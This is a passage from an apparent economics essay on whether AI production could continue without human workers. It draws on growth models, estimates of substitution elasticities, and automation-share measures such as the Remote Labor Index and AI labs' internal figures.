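The third premise assumes that there is a last task, and that machines do it well and in sufficient quantity once they can do it at all. Korinek and Suh consider both the case where there is a last task and the case where there isn't. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, machines take over an ever larger share but never all of them, so the removal loss stays at 100% forever. If there is a limit, as there may be because the human brain has finite computing power, full automation arrives on a definite date. In the economy that *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes, machines improve as data accumulate. When tasks are complements, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

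This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because tasks in these models form a continuum, which can keep shrinking without ever running out. A real supply chain has a huge but finite number of tasks, so one of them must be the last to be automated, unless new tasks that machines can't do keep appearing. Also, "automated" in such models can mean that a machine is the cheaper choice. If machines could already do the remaining tasks at a higher cost than people, the removal loss would have fallen below 100% long before those tasks counted as automated.

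A more serious problem is that the drop is nearly complete only if there are already far more machines than people, measured by the work they can do. In the worked example, if people keep working after full automation, the removal loss is *L*/(*K*+*L*). That is 1% with 100 units of machines per unit of labor, 9% with ten, and 50% with one.

Restrepo's rough figures suggest that could be far off. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers have a combined peak capacity of about 10^21, equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If machines could do every task tomorrow, but needed as much computation as a brain, they could replace only a small fraction of the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, keep AI going. Machines often need much less computation than a brain does for the same job, as in arithmetic, and computing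 capacity is growing fast. But machines would also need bodies, and robot production is still small.

A permanent shortage of machine capacity is possible in theory. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a ceiling on total machine capacity to Restrepo's model. If replacing all the human labor in an essential physical task would take more capacity than the ceiling, people keep doing part of the task forever, even though machines are able to do it. The removal loss would then be below 100%, since the machines could produce something alone, but would never reach zero.

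Restrepo describes two ways the transition could go, depending on what is scarce. If machines already know how to do the work but computing power is scarce, they take over gradually as capacity grows. Machine-only production is possible from early on in this case, so the removal loss also declines gradually. If computing power is plentiful but know-how is scarce, machines take over each task as soon as they can do it, and the pay of people who had only that task left drops at once. Dependence could end suddenly in this second case, most likely if companies had already built very large numbers of robots for other work while one skill, such as fine repair, was still missing. A software update could then give them all that skill within days. If the skill came first, dependence would decline only as fast as factories could build the robots.

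## What growth models predict when the last task is automated

The examples so far held the number of machines fixed, but a growing economy puts part of each year's output into more and better machines, which changes what automating the last task would do. Economists have built growth models to find out whether automation could make growth explode. Few were asking whether machines could carry on without people, but their models imply an answer.

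### Growth limited by what is hard to improve

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation about uneven productivity growth. When productivity rises quickly in a sector such as farming, its products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, while the share of slowly improving sectors grows. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

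Their model uses the same formula as the earlier example but lets the stock of machines grow. They assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The human share of tasks then shrinks forever without reaching zero, and the economy settles into steady growth. If σ is 0.5 and that fraction is 1%, output grows by about 2% a year.

In the simulation, workers keep earning about two-thirds of all income even as they do fewer and fewer of the tasks. In the earlier example, their share fell to 1% by the time machines did 99% of the tasks. The results differ because of the number of machines. The earlier example had 100 units of machines per unit of labor, and there would have to be about 20,000 for workers to earn two-thirds of income at the same point. Even that many machines would be worth only about three years of output, an ordinary ratio for a modern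 economy, because output is so large by then.

Production depends completely on people at every date along this path. With 20,000 units of machines, automating the last 1% of tasks would almost triple output. Machines could then make more machines without being slowed by a shortage of labor. If a fifth of output went into new machines and 5% of the old ones wore out each year, the economy would grow by 15% a year.

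### From complements to substitutes

Growiec uses a two-level production function to explain why the last step matters so much. The sub-tasks of a complex task are complements at the upper level, while people and machines are substitutes within each sub-task at the lower level. If only people can do a certain sub-task, people and machines end up as complements, because the complex task requires the work of both. If machines can do every sub-task, they can replace people throughout.

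A stripped-down version with two sub-tasks shows the mechanism. Leaving out Growiec's weights and constants, and setting σ between the sub-tasks at 0.5, output *T* follows

1/*T* = 1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the amounts of each sub-task done. Suppose there is one unit of labor, and that a unit of machines does as much of sub-task 1 as a unit of labor. Under partial automation, machines can't do sub-task 2 at all. Under full automation, they can do it a quarter as well as people.

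| Units of machines | Output, partial automation | Workers' income share | Output, full automation | Workers' income share | Removal loss, full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 78% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 67% | 0.67 | 67% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 95% | 2.67 | 17% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 11.56 | 4% | 4% |

Output is the same in both cases up to two units of machines, because people are better at sub-task 2 and firms leave it to them. Beyond that point, if machines can't do sub-task 2, everyone ends up working on it and output approaches 1, the limit set by what people can do. Labor becomes the scarce input and takes nearly all the income. If machines can do sub-task 2, firms start using them for it, and each extra machine then adds the same amount to output. Workers' share of income falls toward zero.

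The removal loss is 100% in every row under partial automation, but under full automation it is below 100% even in the top row, where the machines' extra ability makes no difference to output. In Growiec's model, complete dependence on people ends once machines can do the last sub-task, but growth exceeds the human ceiling only when machines are also plentiful. These turning points are sharp because people and machines are perfect substitutes within each sub-task. When Growiec makes them imperfect substitutes, the economy moves gradually from one regime to the next as machines accumulate, but the long-run outcome is the same.

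*AI and Scale* (2026), a model published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, projects a similar pattern for computer vision. By 2035, automation reaches 23% of US firms, which account for 60% of employment. As automation spreads, the elasticity between labor and AI falls from above 1 to below 1, and labor's share of income drops and then recovers. In Growiec's model, labor's share rises at this stage whether or not machines could do the last sub-task, so the recovery alone would not show that workers' prospects are good.

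### Three futures for the US economy

The March 2026 draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper calibrates a model of this kind to American data and first estimates how much past automation contributed to growth. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines kept improving at those tasks, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most growth came from using machines for more tasks, because the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from improving machines at the same tasks.

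The same logic limits what even perfect AI could achieve if it were confined to some tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US output, so infinite software would add about 2% to output if σ were 0.5. If cognitive labor is a third of the economy, making it infinitely productive would add about 18% at their preferred σ of 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Charles Jones in which cognitive labor is half of all inputs and the gain is 19%. The two results are close only because the later one implies a σ of 0.2. At a σ of 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

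These calculations hold the list of automated tasks fixed, so they leave out AI's help in automating the rest. Jones and Tonetti's full model includes it. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They then consider three possibilities for the hardest tasks:

| | Some tasks never automated | Human share shrinks toward zero forever | All tasks automated in finite time |
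|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth if machines improve as in private business | falls to the pace of human improvement | about 19% a year | explodes |
| Long-run growth if machines improve as in the computer sector | falls to the pace of human improvement | explodes | explodes |
| Output if people left | none | none | some, from the start |

The last row follows from Jones and Tonetti's assumptions but is not among their results. Where some tasks are never automated, machines can't do them at all, so production stops without people. In the middle column, machines can do almost any task, but they are so bad at the hardest ones that no finite number could do enough of all of them. In the right-hand column, machines can do every task to some degree from the start, and "automated" means they have become cheaper than people.

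The calibration to private business assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the average gap since 1950. Growth speeds up only slightly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. On one of the three paths, machines could produce something without human labor today, and on another they never will. Growth looks alike on all three for about 75 years, so nobody could use it to tell which path the economy was on until about the end of the century.

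In the computer sector, machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. If the whole economy worked like that, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless a fixed share of tasks always needed people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something missing from the model, such as land or energy, stopped it.

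If the human share shrinks forever, the outcome depends on how strongly research, automation and investment reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is Φ*n*/(1−Φ), where *n* is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. They estimate Φ at 2.06 for the computer sector and 0.95 for private business, and the private business estimate gives the 19% in the table. A small error in Φ would change that figure greatly. Long-run growth would be 9% if Φ were 0.90, and more than 40% if it were about 0.98, the value given by their shortcut for estimating Φ from data. The slow acceleration predicted for the next few decades is therefore a more robust result than the long-run growth rate.

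The draft warns that its numbers may change, and they have changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), renamed the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and showed growth reaching 13%, compared with just under 10% in the March draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post about a later version of the paper, gives its σ as 0.2. The three futures and their order stayed the same.

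Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it predicts that robots will be able to do general labor as well as a typical person by about 2030. It adds that σ "ceases to matter once the weak links are no longer human labor". This is right about dependence on people, because once machines can do all the human tasks well and in sufficient quantity, it no longer matters how essential those tasks are. But it is too strong as a claim about growth, since a shortage of energy would still hold back everything that needs energy.

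### Jobs that growth does not need

Full automation has milder effects in Restrepo's model. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power. If AI also automates science, output grows faster than computing power, but growth still doesn't explode.

Restrepo and Jones and Tonetti disagree because the two models make different assumptions. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate regardless of the rest of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a richer economy buys more machines and research, which lead to further growth. Their assumption seems better suited to a world in which robots build chip plants, though their model leaves out material shortages that could slow growth.

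Supplementary work, which growth doesn't require, may stay partly human forever in Restrepo's model, even though AI could do it. With many people available for hotel work or crafts, wages there are too low to make replacing them with computing power worthwhile. Pay for such work can never exceed the cost of the computing that would replace it. AI could do without a hotel receptionist but not without the only technician who can repair a lithography machine, yet a census of the workforce would count each as one job.

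Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, think that growth may need even less automation than he supposes. They doubt that computing could ever replace athletes, for example, because people pay to watch the human struggle. But growth could continue without limit even if machines did only some tasks, as long as expanding those tasks kept raising output. In their example economy, every task can partly substitute for every other, and expanding any one of them is enough.

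They also give reasons to expect delay. Rare earth minerals and other materials that labor can't make could limit growth even after full automation. Computing may also stay expensive. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although graphics chips and better algorithms have kept AI improving since. They cite an estimate that, for computer vision tasks machines can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

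High machine costs alone wouldn't keep the removal loss at 100%, because expensive machines could still do the work if people left. But firms rarely build machines for work that people do more cheaply, so there might be too few to keep much production going.

### Explosive growth with people still essential

One objection is that the last human task isn't very important, because growth can take off before it is automated. Jones, in an article with the same title as his May talk, writes that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", which is fewer than all of them. In the computer-sector simulation, if the human share of tasks shrinks forever, income approaches infinity before 2060 while people are still doing essential work. The human share would reach zero only when income became infinite.

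If σ is exactly 1, growth doesn't even require the human share to shrink. Suppose people permanently do a tenth of the tasks, and output is

*Y* = (machine work)^0.9 × (human work)^0.1

A thousandfold increase in machine work then raises output about 500 times, but if human work falls to zero, so does output. The formula allows unlimited growth alongside complete dependence on human work because growth comes from adding machine work while people keep working, whereas the removal loss is what happens when they stop.

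The objection is therefore right about growth, which means the growth rate is a poor measure of how much the economy depends on human labor. An economy growing at 30% a year might still stop if a few thousand workers stayed home. Those workers would still protect everyone else during the boom, but the machines' owners would have more money than ever to spend on replacing those workers.

Full automation could also come with almost no economic growth. Machines able to do every task could run out of materials or energy for expansion but still maintain themselves.

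Growth models also treat the economy as a single production process, so a task that is essential to any output is essential to all of it. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may keep for decades: comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sports. Rewiring is the only one of these that AI's physical supply chain clearly needs. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that industrial expansion won't require any of the work that resists automation.

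If that is right, care and teaching could keep measured growth at an ordinary rate, as Baumol's argument suggests, even as mines, power stations and chip plants came to run without human workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation in such an economy would count as permanently incomplete, although AI production within it could still have a removal loss of zero.

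## How easily machine work can stand in for human work

Almost every example so far has set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 1 or below. At those values, a single task that machines can't do reduces output without people to zero. If σ is above 1, production can continue with some tasks left undone, and dependence on people declines gradually as machines become able to do more tasks.

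To see how quickly it fades, suppose machines can do a share β of the tasks, and one unit of machines does one unit of any of these. With *K* units of machines and no people, each machine task gets *K*/β units of work and the other tasks get none. When σ is above 1, an undone task adds nothing to the sum in the CES formula but doesn't pull output to zero, and the formula reduces to

machine-only output = β^(1/(σ−1)) × *K*

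Machines that could do every task would produce *K*. If they can do only 90% of the tasks, they produce 90% of that amount when σ is 2 and 66% when σ is 1.25. Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression in an appendix, but for σ below 1. There it describes how automating more tasks leaves fewer machines for each one when the stock of machines is fixed.

The removal loss also depends on how much the people were adding. With 100 units of machines per unit of labor, as in the earlier example, it is:

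| Share of tasks machines can do (β) | σ of 1 or less | σ = 1.05 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | over 99.9% | 81% | 17% |
| 90% | 100% | 86% | 28% | 6% |
| 99% | 100% | 19% | 5% | 2% |

At a σ of 2, dependence on human labor declines gradually, and most of it is gone once machines can do half the tasks. At a σ of 1.05, no task is essential, but nearly all of the decline comes after machines can do half the tasks, and most of it comes after they can do 90%. A σ slightly above 1 would therefore still produce something close to a threshold.

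A σ of 2 is hard to believe for a single production process, because it would mean that a chip plant could skip a tenth of its steps, move the idle machines to the other steps, and still make 90% as many chips. A σ of 2 is more plausible for a shopping center that closes a tenth of its stores.

### Three elasticities that are easy to confuse

Published elasticities often seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. In a data center, for example, σ describes how far extra cooling could make up for unrepaired servers, which is hardly at all.

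The elasticity of substitution between people and machines at a single task measures how easily one can replace the other, such as whether a robot can stand in for a technician in replacing a failed server. Jones and Tonetti assume that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, as do the economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia in *Data-Driven Automation*. Under this assumption, one machine is worth a fixed number of workers at a given task, and that number is zero if machines can't do the task.

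The elasticity between capital and labor measures how much more equipment per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. If relative wages rise by 10% and firms respond with 3% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.3. This is the elasticity that economists usually estimate, because they can observe wages, equipment prices, and how much labor and equipment firms use.

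In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi and colleagues model machines that learn from data the work generates, and they find that a low σ makes full automation more likely. If tasks are strong complements, the economy has to keep doing those with little data, so data build up there too and machines eventually take over. If tasks substitute easily for one another, capital can concentrate on what machines already do well and leave the rest to people indefinitely. A high σ would therefore make the last human tasks less important but could also weaken the incentive to automate them. However, full automation follows whatever σ is if what machines learn at each task can spread, directly or through other tasks, to all the others.

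### The evidence for a low σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based mainly on estimates for capital and labor. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 such estimates from 121 studies. With each study weighted equally, the average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that many macroeconomic models assume for convenience. But researchers tend to publish positive, statistically significant results, and an imprecise estimate is significant only if it is large. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.5.

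Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to the methods they considered best, such as comparing industries instead of countries and using information on firms' demand for capital. This lowered the estimate to 0.3, with a 95% upper bound of 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, but they still firmly reject a value of 1.

These figures put a ceiling on σ. When wages rise, firms cut back on the tasks people perform, to an extent that depends on σ, and also give some of those tasks to machines. An estimate of the elasticity between capital and labor captures both responses, so σ should be lower than the estimate. If the true elasticity between capital and labor is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's σ is as high as it could be.

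Other studies find more room for substitution. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American manufacturing plants in places with different wages and found an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within plants. Their estimate for manufacturing as a whole is higher, at 0.5 to 0.7, because higher wages also shift sales toward plants that use more machinery and less labor. When they also let the available technology respond to wages, as happens when firms redesign their processes, the elasticity rises but stays below 1. Jones and Tonetti also cite Alwyn Young's 2025 paper, *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, which estimates an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5.

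Substituting machines for labor can be far easier across a whole sector than within a single plant. In 1955 the economist Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy can have an elasticity of substitution of 1 even if no plant in it can substitute machines for labor at all, because customers move from one plant to another. This flexibility wouldn't help much if everyone stopped working, since moving to plants that need fewer workers keeps production going only if some plants need none.

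Some estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are above 1. Oberfield and Raval list one of 1.25 by Karabarbounis and Neiman, and a range of 1.3 to 1.6 by Thomas Piketty. Gechert and colleagues cite later work that attributes the 1.25 estimate to statistical biases. The elasticity is hard to estimate partly because a firm may buy more machines either because wages rose or because the machines got better. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that a history of output, inputs and their marginal products isn't enough to separate these two causes, so researchers need wage differences that are unrelated to technology. Some of the differences Oberfield and Raval use come from climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant.

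### Cheaper computers and their share of income

Jones and Tonetti's other evidence comes from computers. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, and the price of computing has plummeted. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it got cheaper. In American private business, the share going to computers rose in the late 1990s, from around 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones reads this as a sign of weak links, with falling prices reducing the share more than the spread of computers raised it.

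This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the value of σ. When σ is below 1, cheaper computing lowers the share, while giving computers new tasks raises it. The figures show only that the first effect has been stronger since about 2000. The second effect was stronger in the late 1990s, and it could be again if AI takes over tasks quickly. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss much of the boom in AI spending.

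Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* finds, by contrast, that computing, communications equipment and intellectual property, taken together, are substitutes for labor, while traditional capital is a complement. An earlier version, which used data from nine European countries for 1996 to 2020, put the elasticity between this group of capital and labor above 1 and found that it rose until 2008 and then fell. These results don't show that σ is above 1, because cheap computers could have replaced a lot of labor by taking over task after task, even if the remaining tasks were all essential.

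Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting gives a weaker reason to doubt a σ much above 0.3. If σ were 0.5, their method would imply that workers' productivity at their tasks, combined with all sources of growth other than better machines, had shrunk by at least 0.9% a year since 1950, which is hard to believe. But the calculation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines did in each decade, and halving the resulting rate of automation would raise this growth rate by more than a percentage point.

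Automation's effect on growth depends heavily on where σ lies within the range of these estimates. Unlimited automation of a third of the economy would raise output by about 18% at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, by 50% if σ were 0.5, and by 238% if it were 0.75.

### What the critics dispute

People who expect faster growth than Jones and Tonetti don't necessarily think σ is high. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, mostly objects to other parts of their model. In the model, new ideas join a common stock that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI. Its parameters come from past decades, although AI may change how quickly research produces new ideas.

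If Coey is right about targeted research and digital workers, machines will reach the last human task sooner, but σ could still be as low as Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey also suggests that people and machines may do bottleneck tasks jointly. For example, better diagnostic tools could let a technician repair ten times as many lithography machines, which would speed up growth without making the technician any less essential.

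Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor should rise above 1, perhaps unevenly, as machines learn to do more of what people do. Capital and labor are now complements, because a factory with hardly anyone to operate it produces very little. Once the elasticity passes 1, capital can produce everything people consume, along with more capital, and output can grow without more labor.

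Labor can remain valuable in such an economy. For example, suppose output is

*Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)²

which has an elasticity of 2 between capital and labor. With 100 units of machines and one of labor, output is 121. Without labor it would be 100, so the removal loss is 17%. If the machines increase to 10,000 units, the wage rises from 11 to 101 while the removal loss falls to 2%.

Trammell's argument is compatible with a low σ because, as in Growiec's model, machines that can do every task can replace people throughout. So an elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labor today doesn't mean that machines will always need people. The measured elasticity could also rise above 1 because firms were automating many tasks at once, even if output without people was still zero because of one task that machines couldn't do.

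### Estimates for AI

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary equipment and structures. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, notes that there are no direct estimates for AI in Latin America. It tests elasticities of substitution between AI and workers from 0.8 to 1.6, a range that includes both complements and substitutes.

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, treat AI hardware as a separate kind of capital and find that its quality-adjusted price fell 97% between 2013 and 2024. For the whole US economy, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and a bundle of skilled labor and equipment, which makes the two mild complements. The estimate describes the early years of adoption. AI has a weight of only about 2.4% in their production function, and most of the AI capital is very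 recent, with the stock growing from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The estimate is also close enough to 1 that a modest error could mean the true value is above 1, which would make them substitutes.

The forecasting group Epoch wrote that it knew of no good estimate of how well more insight could make up for fewer experiments in AI research. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch used Oberfield and Raval's work on manufacturing as a guide. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to produce an estimate from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

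The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor depends almost entirely on how computing power is measured. If it is measured as raw computation, the elasticity is 2.58. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if the two were good substitutes. If computing power is measured as the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. As models grew, each large experiment became more expensive, even though computation became cheaper.

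Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They say their checks gave similar results, but one check, which calculates computing costs differently, lowers the estimate for raw computation from 2.58 to 0.89.

These estimates also don't measure how easily AI can replace people. Whitfill and Wu ask what happens once AI can replace human researchers perfectly. A low elasticity would then mean that a shortage of computing power slows research, whether people or AI do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to the question of dependence on human labor, since its research tasks include some that only people can do. But it assumes that σ between those tasks is below 1 and doesn't estimate it.

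### Estimates from economies full of workers

A more basic limitation of all these estimates is that they come from economies with plenty of workers and describe how firms respond when labor becomes somewhat more expensive. Oberfield and Raval define their elasticity as the response to a small change in relative costs, without assuming any particular formula for the economy as a whole. Wage differences between American cities are tiny compared with the difference between having workers and having none.

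Such an estimate could mislead badly. Suppose the formula in the last example holds only while at least a thousand repair workers are on the job, and output is zero with any fewer. In a country with millions of workers, a perfect study would still find an elasticity of 2. Anyone who relied on it would predict a removal loss of 17%, when the true loss would be 100%.

The error could also go the other way. Machines might be able to run a crude version of the economy alone, at 5% of normal output. As with the machines that did the last task badly, the data would not show this while people were still working. An economist who estimated σ at 0.3 would conclude that output without people would be zero.

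An estimate of how easily AI can replace labor in one decade could also be wrong for the next. In *AI and Scale*, the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI falls as more firms find AI worth the fixed cost of training it.

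## Why the share of work automated is a poor measure of independence

The percentage of work that machines already do doesn't show whether they could do the rest, so a figure near 100% doesn't necessarily mean that people are almost dispensable. Companies and economists publish such percentages, and counting automated work looks easier than estimating an elasticity. But the result depends on which tasks are on the list, how much weight each one gets, and what qualifies as automated.

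### How to build an automation share

American official statistics record what firms pay for labor and machines, but not what fraction of tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti needed that fraction for their growth accounting. They considered hiring research assistants to comb the literature, then gave the job to ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches many sources before it answers. For each sector it listed tasks, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one in a given year. The paper's text mentions 150 tasks per sector, while the instructions in its appendix, for the car industry, ask for 100. The automation share is the plain average over the list. For American private business it comes out like this, next to the share of income that goes to capital:

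| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Share of income going to capital | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

The second row could also be read as an automation share, since it weights the contribution of machines (and buildings) by what firms pay for it. By this measure, automation stayed flat for fifty years and is now about half the other figure.

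Weighting tasks by hours gives yet another answer. Jones and Tonetti mention that one combine harvester replaces dozens of workers. Suppose it replaces fifty but can't bring in the harvest without a driver. Machines then do 98% of the work if we measure by the hours the harvest would take by hand, but only 50% if we count two tasks, threshing the grain and steering the combine.

Jones and Tonetti have a good reason to weight tasks equally, because their model already includes each task's importance in the productivity terms. The 81% figure is therefore the right input for their calculation, but it is a poor measure of how close the economy is to running without people.

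The rules for the list also affect the share. Every task had to be essential, something people could do in principle, and something the industry did in 1950 as well as today. The second rule leaves out work that only machines can do, which lowers the share automated. The third leaves out newer work, much of which people may still do, so it probably raises the share. Repairing a lithography machine, for example, could be included only as part of an older, broader task such as repairing machinery.

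The measure is also ambiguous when a task is partly automated. The instructions define automation as doing a task without human involvement, but they allow fractions such as 35% and tell the model to account for how many producers have automated the task. So 35% could mean that 35% of plants do the task entirely by machine, or that machines do 35% of it in every plant. If all the workers went home, some plants could still do the task in the first case, but none could in the second.

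Jones and Tonetti test what happens if ChatGPT's estimates are too generous. Their series implies that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At half that rate, starting from the same 33%, the automated share would have reached only 64% by 2023. They had found that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but halving the rate lowers that minimum to 0.1. Productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year. At the original rate, none of that growth had to come from people getting better at their tasks or from other sources, but at the halved rate up to 1.1 points could have. The draft leaves blank how much growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950.

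Halving the rate is a stress test, and nothing in the paper suggests the true rate is that low. But the series has no margins of error yet. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to estimate them.

### What the current figures count

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known measure of how much work AI can do unaided. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

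In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six projects, or 2.5%. *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic's new model of that name had reached 41.3% by November 2026, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is very fast progress on a test of finished, paid work, but here too the result depends on how tasks are weighted. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so its rate by value was 1.2%, half the headline figure. The scoring is also all or nothing, so an agent that completes most of a project scores zero, the same as one that returns a corrupted file. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the work agents delivered in 2025 was incomplete and 46% was of poor quality, so some of the failures may have been useful to a client with no alternative.

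The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labor, work that requires talking to the client, and teamwork. They point out that an agent scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they didn't test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The percentage covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. If researchers respond to better agents by handing over harder tasks, the percentage could fall while the agents improve.

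The average also hides large differences between kinds of tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. With equal numbers of the two, the average success rate would be 52%. With nine monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 74%, even though the agents would be no better at either.

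The measure depends just as much on what counts as success. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only the tasks done unaided would cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a third, even higher figure. As of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure. Engineers still set the goals and review the results, and the company expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes.

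These figures cover only work done on a computer, not mining, generating power or repairing machines. They could all reach 100% while AI still depended on people for every chip and kilowatt-hour.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Even an automation share that covered the whole supply chain could be a misleading measure of independence. Suppose robots do 95% of the jobs in one data center, but none of them can splice a cut fiber-optic cable. In a second data center, people do 60% of the jobs because they are cheaper, although the robots on site could do all of the jobs slowly. If the people left, the first data center would go offline as soon as a cable was cut, while the second would keep running at reduced capacity despite its much lower automation share.

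In the first data center, machines can't do one essential task at all, but the share of work automated barely reflects this. A single task among hundreds hardly affects an average, yet it can keep the removal loss at 100%. The AI exposure indices that Gans and Goldfarb criticize have the same weakness.

In the second, the share leaves out machines that could already do the remaining human work passably. An automation share normally records who does a task now, and firms leave work to people for many reasons other than necessity. As the earlier example showed, machines that are a hundredth as productive as people at the last tasks can reduce the removal loss to 17%, even if firms never use them while people are available.

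Jones and Tonetti's three possible futures all start with 81% of work automated, but only one starts with machines that could produce something without people.

Anthropic's 80% figure leaves the same question open. People still choose which problems to work on, which could be because Claude can't or because nobody has asked it to. Anthropic has some evidence from 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

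Anthropic picked moments when the person's choice could have been better, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers, but it does suggest that Claude could direct some of the research passably if needed. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential, while two researchers closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. If every researcher left, Anthropic's research might slow down, drift or stop, and we can't tell which from the share of code that Claude writes.

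### A period when nobody knows

Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which this uncertainty would extend to all of AI production. AIs would do most of the research and development and many robots would be at work, but people would still do scattered tasks along the supply chain.

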